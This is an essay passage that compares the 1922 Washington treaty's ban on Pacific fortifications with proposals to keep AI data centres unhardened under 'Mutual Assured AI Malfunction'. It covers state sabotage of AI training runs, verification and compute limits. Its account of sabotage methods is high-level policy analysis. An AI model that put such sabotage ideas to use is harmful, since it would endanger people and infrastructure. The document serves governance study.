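The freeze ended because it was in the same treaty as the ship ratio. Japan denounced the treaty to escape the ratio, while its ambassador was still willing to discuss keeping the ban on fortifications. If Article XIX had been a separate treaty, Japan's notice would not have ended it. The Americans might then have given notice themselves, since they had accepted the freeze in return for the ratio.

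Some Americans put more weight on Japan's conquests in China. Davis told the September meeting that in 1922 the United States had given up its superiority in the Pacific for a pledge of political stability, and had got extreme instability instead. Japan had broken the Nine-Power Treaty in Manchuria. But in June 1934, almost three years after the attack there, Roosevelt had proposed renewing the Washington and London treaties for at least ten years, which would presumably have kept the freeze. At the end of 1934, an American diplomatic telegram published by the State Department distinguished Japan's lawful denunciation of the naval treaty from its illegal breach of the Nine-Power Treaty, and left the breach for another time.

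After Japan seized Manchuria, the United States was still willing to keep Article XIX as long as Japan observed the naval ratio. Japan's conduct in China mattered more in 1936, when it made American officials unwilling to bind themselves just to preserve one surviving clause. Their refusal to renew the article mentioned that conduct in only half a sentence and focused on the naval dispute, although diplomats may have deliberately played down the most sensitive subject.

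No government valued the freeze very highly. The Admiralty was indifferent, the American army had written off the Philippines, and Japan left the British question unanswered for months. The Americans at the September meeting refused to continue the freeze because they thought Japan wanted it and would be getting it without giving anything in return. Indifference alone cannot explain their refusal, because a government that has no use for a right can easily sign it away. But their lack of interest in building explains why they made no counter-offer, since they could refuse, leave the islands as they were, and lose nothing that year.

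### A separate treaty

A renewed Article XIX might have lasted two or three years. Britain and the United States built little in the frozen zone before 1939, so they could easily have complied, and there is no good evidence that Japan built major works on the listed islands in those years either.

After that the freeze would probably have failed. Without the ratio, Japan could have built as many battleships as it could afford while the treaty still barred an American fleet base near its coast, and Washington would not have tolerated that for long once Japanese building became visible. By 1940 Congress was also paying for an air station on Wake, which the freeze would have forbidden. The British amendment would have added a right to extend existing works, which the 1922 treaty did not list, making it even harder to say what counted as a breach.

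To have a better chance, a freeze would have had to be part of a larger bargain. The *Monitor* article reported that Washington would consider one linked to the neutralisation of the Philippines or to a new settlement of the whole Far East. Full-scale war between Japan and China began in July 1937 and ruled out any such settlement. Even a lasting treaty on the old terms would not have covered the mandated islands, where Japan did most of its known building.

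### The first years without limits

Britain at first acted almost as if the freeze were still in force. In July 1937, according to Hansard, it was carrying out only the modernisation at Hong Kong that Article XIX had allowed and had not decided whether to go further. The government told Parliament that it did not know what Japan or the United States planned for their islands. The Gin Drinkers Line followed later in the decade. The United States kept to its assurance longer and paid for no works at Guam until 1941.

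The treaty of March 1936 limited the guns of new battleships to 14 inches, provided that Japan agreed. Japan declined on 27 March 1937, according to Hansard (1937), and the limit rose to 16 inches. According to Papers Past's *Naval Intentions*, the British government confirmed in June that it was exchanging no naval information with Japan, because the old treaties had ended and Japan had not joined the new one.

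In 1936 Japan denied rumours that it was designing a giant battleship. In November 1937 it laid down the *Yamato*, which Hall puts at 66,000 tons, nearly twice the old treaty limit. Britain, France and the United States did not know the ship's size, and in February 1938 they asked Japan for information and assurances about what it was building. Hansard (1938) records that Japan refused within a week.

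## What the episode suggests for agreements to keep AI sites exposed

Since 2025 a few writers on AI have suggested that rival states make a promise similar to Article XIX, not to shield their most important AI data centres from attack. The idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI.

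"Superintelligence Strategy" discusses superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The paper argues that a state with sole control of it could overpower every other state, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore try to sabotage the project before it succeeded. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states hold back from a bid for AI dominance because others could sabotage it. The sabotage might begin with covert interference in a training run, the long computation that produces a model, and escalate to cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres.

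For now, AI projects are easy to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point to lax security, fragile chip supply chains, and data centres so large and hot that companies cannot easily put them underground. But a determined government could pay for the digging and accept the delay. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore suggest formal understandings not to fortify AI sites, and recommend building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few civilians. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, raise an international ban on putting data centres in bunkers or on submarines as a question for research.

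### Earlier lessons from the Washington treaty

Several writers have applied the Washington treaty to AI, but they use its rules on ships and withdrawal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that the treaty named the ships each power had to scrap. Barnett and Scher mention the scrapping as a precedent for dismantling data centres and chip factories. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how parties could leave. None of them applies Article XIX, so the comparison here is new and untested by specialists.

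The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, written a week before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, treats the treaty as a warning. It argues that Japan's withdrawal left the other powers with navies planned around limits Japan no longer recognised. That is partly true, but Japan gave two years' notice, and the United States was well below its own limits because Congress had not paid for the ships.

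People have been drawing conflicting lessons from this treaty for a century. In the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's book, Ernest May writes that Harold and Margaret Sprout, who published the first serious history of the conference in 1940, recommended both taking risks for peace and policing the results. The second lesson prevailed in the early Cold War. In the debate over the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, sceptics cited the naval treaties as proof that such agreements needed strict enforcement.

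After American-Soviet arms talks ran into political trouble in the 1970s and 1980s, scholars used the Washington conference to warn against signing agreements without lasting public support. By July 1991, with the Soviet Union weakening, the U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* cited its treaties as an example of mutual benefit. More recently, *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) applied their example to nuclear rivalry among the United States, China and Russia.

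Each generation drew the lesson from the freeze that suited its own argument. Similarly, *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) describes some people as welcoming the analogy between nuclear treaties and AI and others as finding it a distraction. The freeze was one clause of one treaty, so it cannot show whether an AI agreement would work, but negotiators can check a new draft for the details that caused trouble before.

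### Guam, the ABM Treaty and a data centre

Hendrycks and colleagues cite as their precedent the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against long-range missiles. Each could defend two places, and after 1974 only one. A government whose cities were exposed to retaliation would presumably not dare to strike first, and neither side would need extra missiles to get through the other's defences.

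| | Article XIX, 1922 | ABM Treaty, 1972 | Ban on hardening AI sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays exposed | Outlying islands | Cities and most missile bases | The AI projects themselves |
| What the parties may still build | Fleets, within the ratio | Missiles, within separate limits | Data centres and AI models |
| Who would exploit the exposure | An enemy seizing islands in a war | The victim of a nuclear attack, in retaliation | A rival, before a project succeeds |
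| Hoped-for result | Neither fleet can easily fight near the other's home | Neither side strikes first | Neither side bids for dominance |

Article XIX limited forward bases in order to limit attack, since Guam could not threaten Japan without docks. A data centre without a bunker can still train a powerful model, so an agreement to keep AI sites exposed is more like a treaty that let the United States build a complete fleet base at Guam as long as it mounted no guns there. That treaty would have reassured Japan only if Japan was sure it could destroy the base in time.

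The closest AI equivalent of the ban on docks is a limit on computing power. Scher and colleagues propose banning any training run of more than 10^24 operations and monitoring those above 10^22. A promise not to harden data centres could supplement such a limit, but it would not stop anyone from building a dangerous model.

The damage from an attack would also differ, because Guam was a distant outpost, while most important AI sites are in their owners' homelands and are also used for other work. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls continuity of computing a national security priority, because interruptions at data centres could put vital national functions at risk. As governments come to rely on these sites, the pressure to protect them will grow.

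A government also has to protect its AI from theft, a problem the negotiators of 1922 did not have with Guam. Barnett and Scher explain that MAIM needs security strong enough to stop terrorists and other groups from stealing a model, but weak enough to let rival states watch the project and sabotage it. Concrete and air defences do little to prevent theft, so a treaty could ban them and still allow better locks. Computer security is harder to limit in this way, because the same measures keep out both criminals and foreign intelligence services.

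Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, thinks MAIM turns nuclear deterrence upside down. As Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, puts it, peace rested on neither side being able to win by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the nuclear case. A first strike is worth attempting only if its prize exceeds

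*V*\* = [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] / *π*

where *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can retaliate, *D* is the damage from retaliation, and *I* can be read as the cost of making the attempt. Suppose *D* is 100 and *I* is 5. With a 90 per cent chance of success, the prize must be worth about 17. With a 10 per cent chance, it must be worth 950, so an enemy that can reliably hit back makes attack unattractive.

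The paper assumes that this restraint disappears in an AI race, because the winner would dominate the loser too completely for the loser to retaliate, and a winner that lost control of its AI would ruin both. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether winning would bring complete domination, and Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly. If they are right, a state that fell behind would have less reason to attack.

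Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage under MAIM is meant to stop the project itself, so MAIM does not depend on retaliation. In this respect Article XIX is a better precedent than the ABM Treaty. It kept the American fleet's bases far from Japan, which made an attack likely to fail without any threat of punishment.

That kind of deterrence works only while the obstacle is hard to overcome. Distance was a lasting obstacle, although the navy eventually found ways to overcome it with floating docks and tankers. Sabotage may be a less lasting one. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis points out that developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy, and that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably hit only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. He expects sabotage to delay a determined state but not stop it.

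### What each side would pay

Japan accepted a smaller fleet in return for the freeze, and the Americans refused to renew it in 1936 partly because Japan was no longer offering anything in exchange. In a similar trade over AI, China might accept a lower limit on computing power if the United States promised not to move its largest data centres underground. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The Americans would keep their lead, and China would know that it could still interrupt an American attempt to use that lead to become dominant.

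It would be hard to keep the two halves of the bargain roughly equal in value. A fleet ratio changes slowly because battleships take years to build, but one new model could erase a seven-month lead. The United States would then be exposing its data centres to protect an advantage it no longer had. The R Street Institute objects to the American half of any such bargain because a country that restrains its own companies gives others a chance to catch up.

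MAIM's supporters hope that pressure can partly replace concessions. Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence could push reluctant states into agreements that benefit both sides. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state would have to threaten sabotage to obtain inspections but would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hughes had an easier task in 1921 because Kato himself had asked for the freeze.

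### A record of what exists

Article XIX froze the status quo without recording it, and an agreement on AI sites could have the same flaw. Suppose it bans further hardening from January 2028, and in 2030 a satellite photographs a thick concrete roof over a data centre's cooling plant. The owner says the roof was in the original design. Without drawings or measurements from 2028, no outsider can prove otherwise.

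A useful inventory would have to cover both the computing and its protection. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how to inventory the computing. Governments would declare their chips, and inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because such sites may be hard to find and the supply chain for chips is narrow. Scher and colleagues would ban unmonitored facilities from holding any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025.

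Inspectors who count the chips at a site would also need to record its depth, the thickness of its walls, its power and cooling connections, and any air defences to judge how well it would survive a bomb.

Governments would dislike handing over a list of their sites' weak points. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain that monitoring is difficult because the openness that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses for an enemy to exploit. This is an unwanted side effect in most arms control, but it is close to the purpose of an agreement to stay exposed, since each side is supposed to know that the other could attack. However, the list would be just as useful in a war over Taiwan as against a dangerous AI project. The Americans of the 1930s would have had similar reasons not to give Japan a list of Corregidor's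 guns and tunnels.

The technical outlook for inspection is better than in 1922. Satellites can detect large data centres, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that with preparation, including building verification devices into chips, most of the foreseeable problems of checking large-scale computing would be ones that nuclear inspectors have already solved. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the methods they surveyed still needed years of development, but that inspectors with enough physical access could often verify compliance without them.

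### Bunkers, mines and ordinary buildings

Underground data centres raise the same problem as the airfields on Japan's mandated islands, which could serve trade as well as war. Some companies already put servers in old mines and bunkers for reasons unrelated to missile attack. A data centre in a former mine in Norway, for example, uses cold fjord water for cooling. A treaty that banned all underground sites would ban these too, but an exception for civil sites would let a government claim that any bunker was built to cut cooling costs.

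The test that worked best for the islands was whether a project went beyond what trade required and whether the military controlled it. Flood walls and spare generators at an AI site would pass easily, but a hundred metres of rock, blast doors and a military construction crew would not. Many cases would be harder to judge, such as a roof strengthened against small drones, since terrorists as well as armies can fly them.

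The ABM Treaty had the same trouble with radar, which can guide defensive missiles or give warning of an attack. It required each side to build new early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outward. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, and admitted only in 1989 that it broke the treaty. The location rule helped because an outsider could check it without knowing what the radar was for. A limit on how deep data centres may be built would have the same advantage.

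Dispersal would be much harder to limit than bunkers. Spreading chips over twenty cities makes them harder to destroy, but a company may do it only to be near its customers or to find enough electricity. A ban on bunkers could therefore still allow the most effective form of protection.

A rival would also have to know which data centre to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that inspections would help states avoid wrecking sites that only run consumer services. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), doubts that governments would make this distinction accurately and in time. In Arnold's example, Washington mistakes a Chinese stockpile of advanced chips for a bid for superintelligence when China is only preparing a national cloud service.

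One possible answer is to design sites so that they can do only the permitted work. Scher and Thiergart describe a cluster of 128 chips with fast links to one another and very slow links to the outside. It could answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. A shallow harbour similarly keeps out battleships. But Saipan's harbour, though poorly suited to large warships, was useful to seaplanes, and chips that cannot train a large model together may still run many AI systems that do research.

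### Equal words for unequal countries

American critics of Article XIX complained that the United States gave up far more than Japan by making the same promise, because Japan was already close to the disputed islands. A ban on hardening AI sites could be unequal for a different reason. A site's exposure to sabotage depends on how easily a rival can find it and learn what it is doing, as well as how easily the rival can break into it or blow it up. Arnold considers Chinese laboratories much harder to infiltrate than American ones, and thinks China's government has far more freedom to watch its own people for spies. If both countries promised only not to physically fortify their sites, the American sites would probably remain more exposed. China's leading companies publish more of their models, which reduces the difference somewhat.

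How quickly a country could recover from an attack also matters. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt site would take twelve. A country with spare chips, electricity and builders might replace a destroyed site within a year, while one that depended on imported chips could take far longer. Gardiner judged the naval treaty this way, by estimating how many years the United States would need to fight its way back to the Far East. Negotiators of an AI agreement could likewise estimate how many months each side would lose in an attack.

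Exemptions would need similar care. The 1922 treaty left the United States free to fortify Hawaii and Britain free to fortify Singapore. Governments would probably insist on exempting military computing from any ban on hardening. They could then move their most dangerous AI work into the exempt buildings without breaking the agreement's terms.

### How the agreement would end

Japan left the Washington treaty to escape the ship ratio, and the freeze on fortifications ended when the treaty did. If a ban on hardening AI sites were one clause of a wider agreement on computing power, a dispute over chip exports could likewise end the ban even if both governments still wanted it.

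Putting the ban in a separate treaty would not remove its connection to the rest of the bargain. The ABM Treaty was separate from START II, a treaty on nuclear warheads, but the day after the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. A government that has accepted exposure in return for something else will reconsider when it stops receiving it, even if the two are in separate treaties. A separate treaty would at least let both sides keep the ban if they wished, without having to renegotiate it from scratch as Britain tried to do in 1936.

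Finke recommends a four-month notice period for an agreement limiting computing power, so that members could respond if an outside country suddenly built a large data centre. About 28 per cent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter periods. The Washington treaty required two years' notice, a small part of the time needed to build a fleet base. Singapore's large dry dock, for example, opened more than sixteen years after the Admiralty chose the site.

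Four months might also be enough warning of a bunker, since excavation is slow and visible, but it might not be enough warning of a state developing superintelligence without one. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from fully automated AI research to superintelligence at months to years, and Abecassis notes that others think the step could happen too quickly for rivals to respond. A government might give notice, start the research in its existing buildings and finish before anyone began excavating. The notice period would therefore have to account for the speed of research as well as construction.

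### When the important sites change

Article XIX restricted docks and coast guns, but by the late 1930s aircraft had made a runway on Saipan more important than many of the forts the treaty article covered. The Oxford political scientist Hedley Bull described a related effect during the nuclear talks of the 1970s. According to Goldstein and Maurer, he argued that limits on big-gun warships had encouraged work on aircraft carriers and submarines, and that limiting only intercontinental missiles could redirect effort in the same way.

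For AI, the change could come from better algorithms, which let developers get the same ability from less computing. Scher and colleagues expect that by the time their agreement took effect, a model trained at their limit of 10^24 operations would be more capable, perhaps much more capable, than one trained with the same number of operations in 2025. China's DeepSeek-R1, which was close to the best models of its time, had needed only about four times that limit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year.

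At that rate, the same training job needs one thirty-sixth as much computing after two years. A run that occupies a 900-megawatt data centre today would then fit in a 25-megawatt one, even with no improvement in chips. An agreement that listed only the largest sites of 2026 could miss smaller sites where a state was repeating that year's most dangerous work in 2028.

The largest sites would still matter, because developers use the same gains to train better models on all the computing they have. Smaller sites would become important too, much as aircraft made islands without harbours valuable while harbours stayed useful.

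Location may also matter less. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training could let many data centres, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, carry out one large run together. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly expect deterrence by sabotage to be temporary because hardware and algorithms are improving.

The Washington treaty provided for a conference on technical developments after eight years. An AI agreement would need to revise its list of sites at least yearly. It would also need a way to add sites without everyone's consent each time, or the power with the newest kind of site could refuse to list it.

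### Reassurance or invitation

On a hopeful view, an early ban on burying AI data centres would mostly require companies to continue as they are, since few have buried their largest ones and doing so would slow them down. Article XIX similarly appealed to a Congress that did not want to pay to fortify Guam, and there is no good evidence that Japan broke it.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that a rival that hardened its sites despite warnings would confirm its hostile intentions. The history suggests caution about that inference, since Japan was secretive about its mandated islands long before the major building there. A state might bury a data centre because it was preparing to dominate its rivals, or because they had threatened to bomb the site. An explicit ban would help, since digging would then be a breach whatever the motive.

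Critics doubt that the threat behind MAIM would work. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other obsessively and may misread what it sees. The Modern War Institute at West Point questions whether rivals would recognise the critical moment before superintelligence. Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

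Mazarr wants the two countries to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes while hiding, dispersing and hardening their own, which is nearly the opposite of agreed exposure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also seek stability by making AI infrastructure more resilient.

The Pacific record supports part of this criticism. Leaving the Philippines exposed reassured Japan's leaders while they feared an American attack, but it made the islands easier to conquer once those leaders wanted to expand. Fortification did not guarantee safety either, since Japan captured Britain's fortified base at Singapore. Mazarr's plan would also require each government to trust a rival whose most important work it could no longer see.

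American and Chinese officials are talking about AI but are far from any such choice. Before the Trump-Xi summit, the R Street Institute wanted the talks to set up channels for managing crises, but warned against letting the talks drift toward enforceable limits. It also complained that China had sent diplomats instead of engineers to the discussions the Biden administration launched in 2023, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side of the new ones.

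Even without a treaty, either government could use a crisis channel to give the other notice of large underground works, just as Britain gave Tokyo and Washington notice of the Hong Kong aerodrome. The notice would not be binding, but it would start a dated record of sites, which Article XIX never had.
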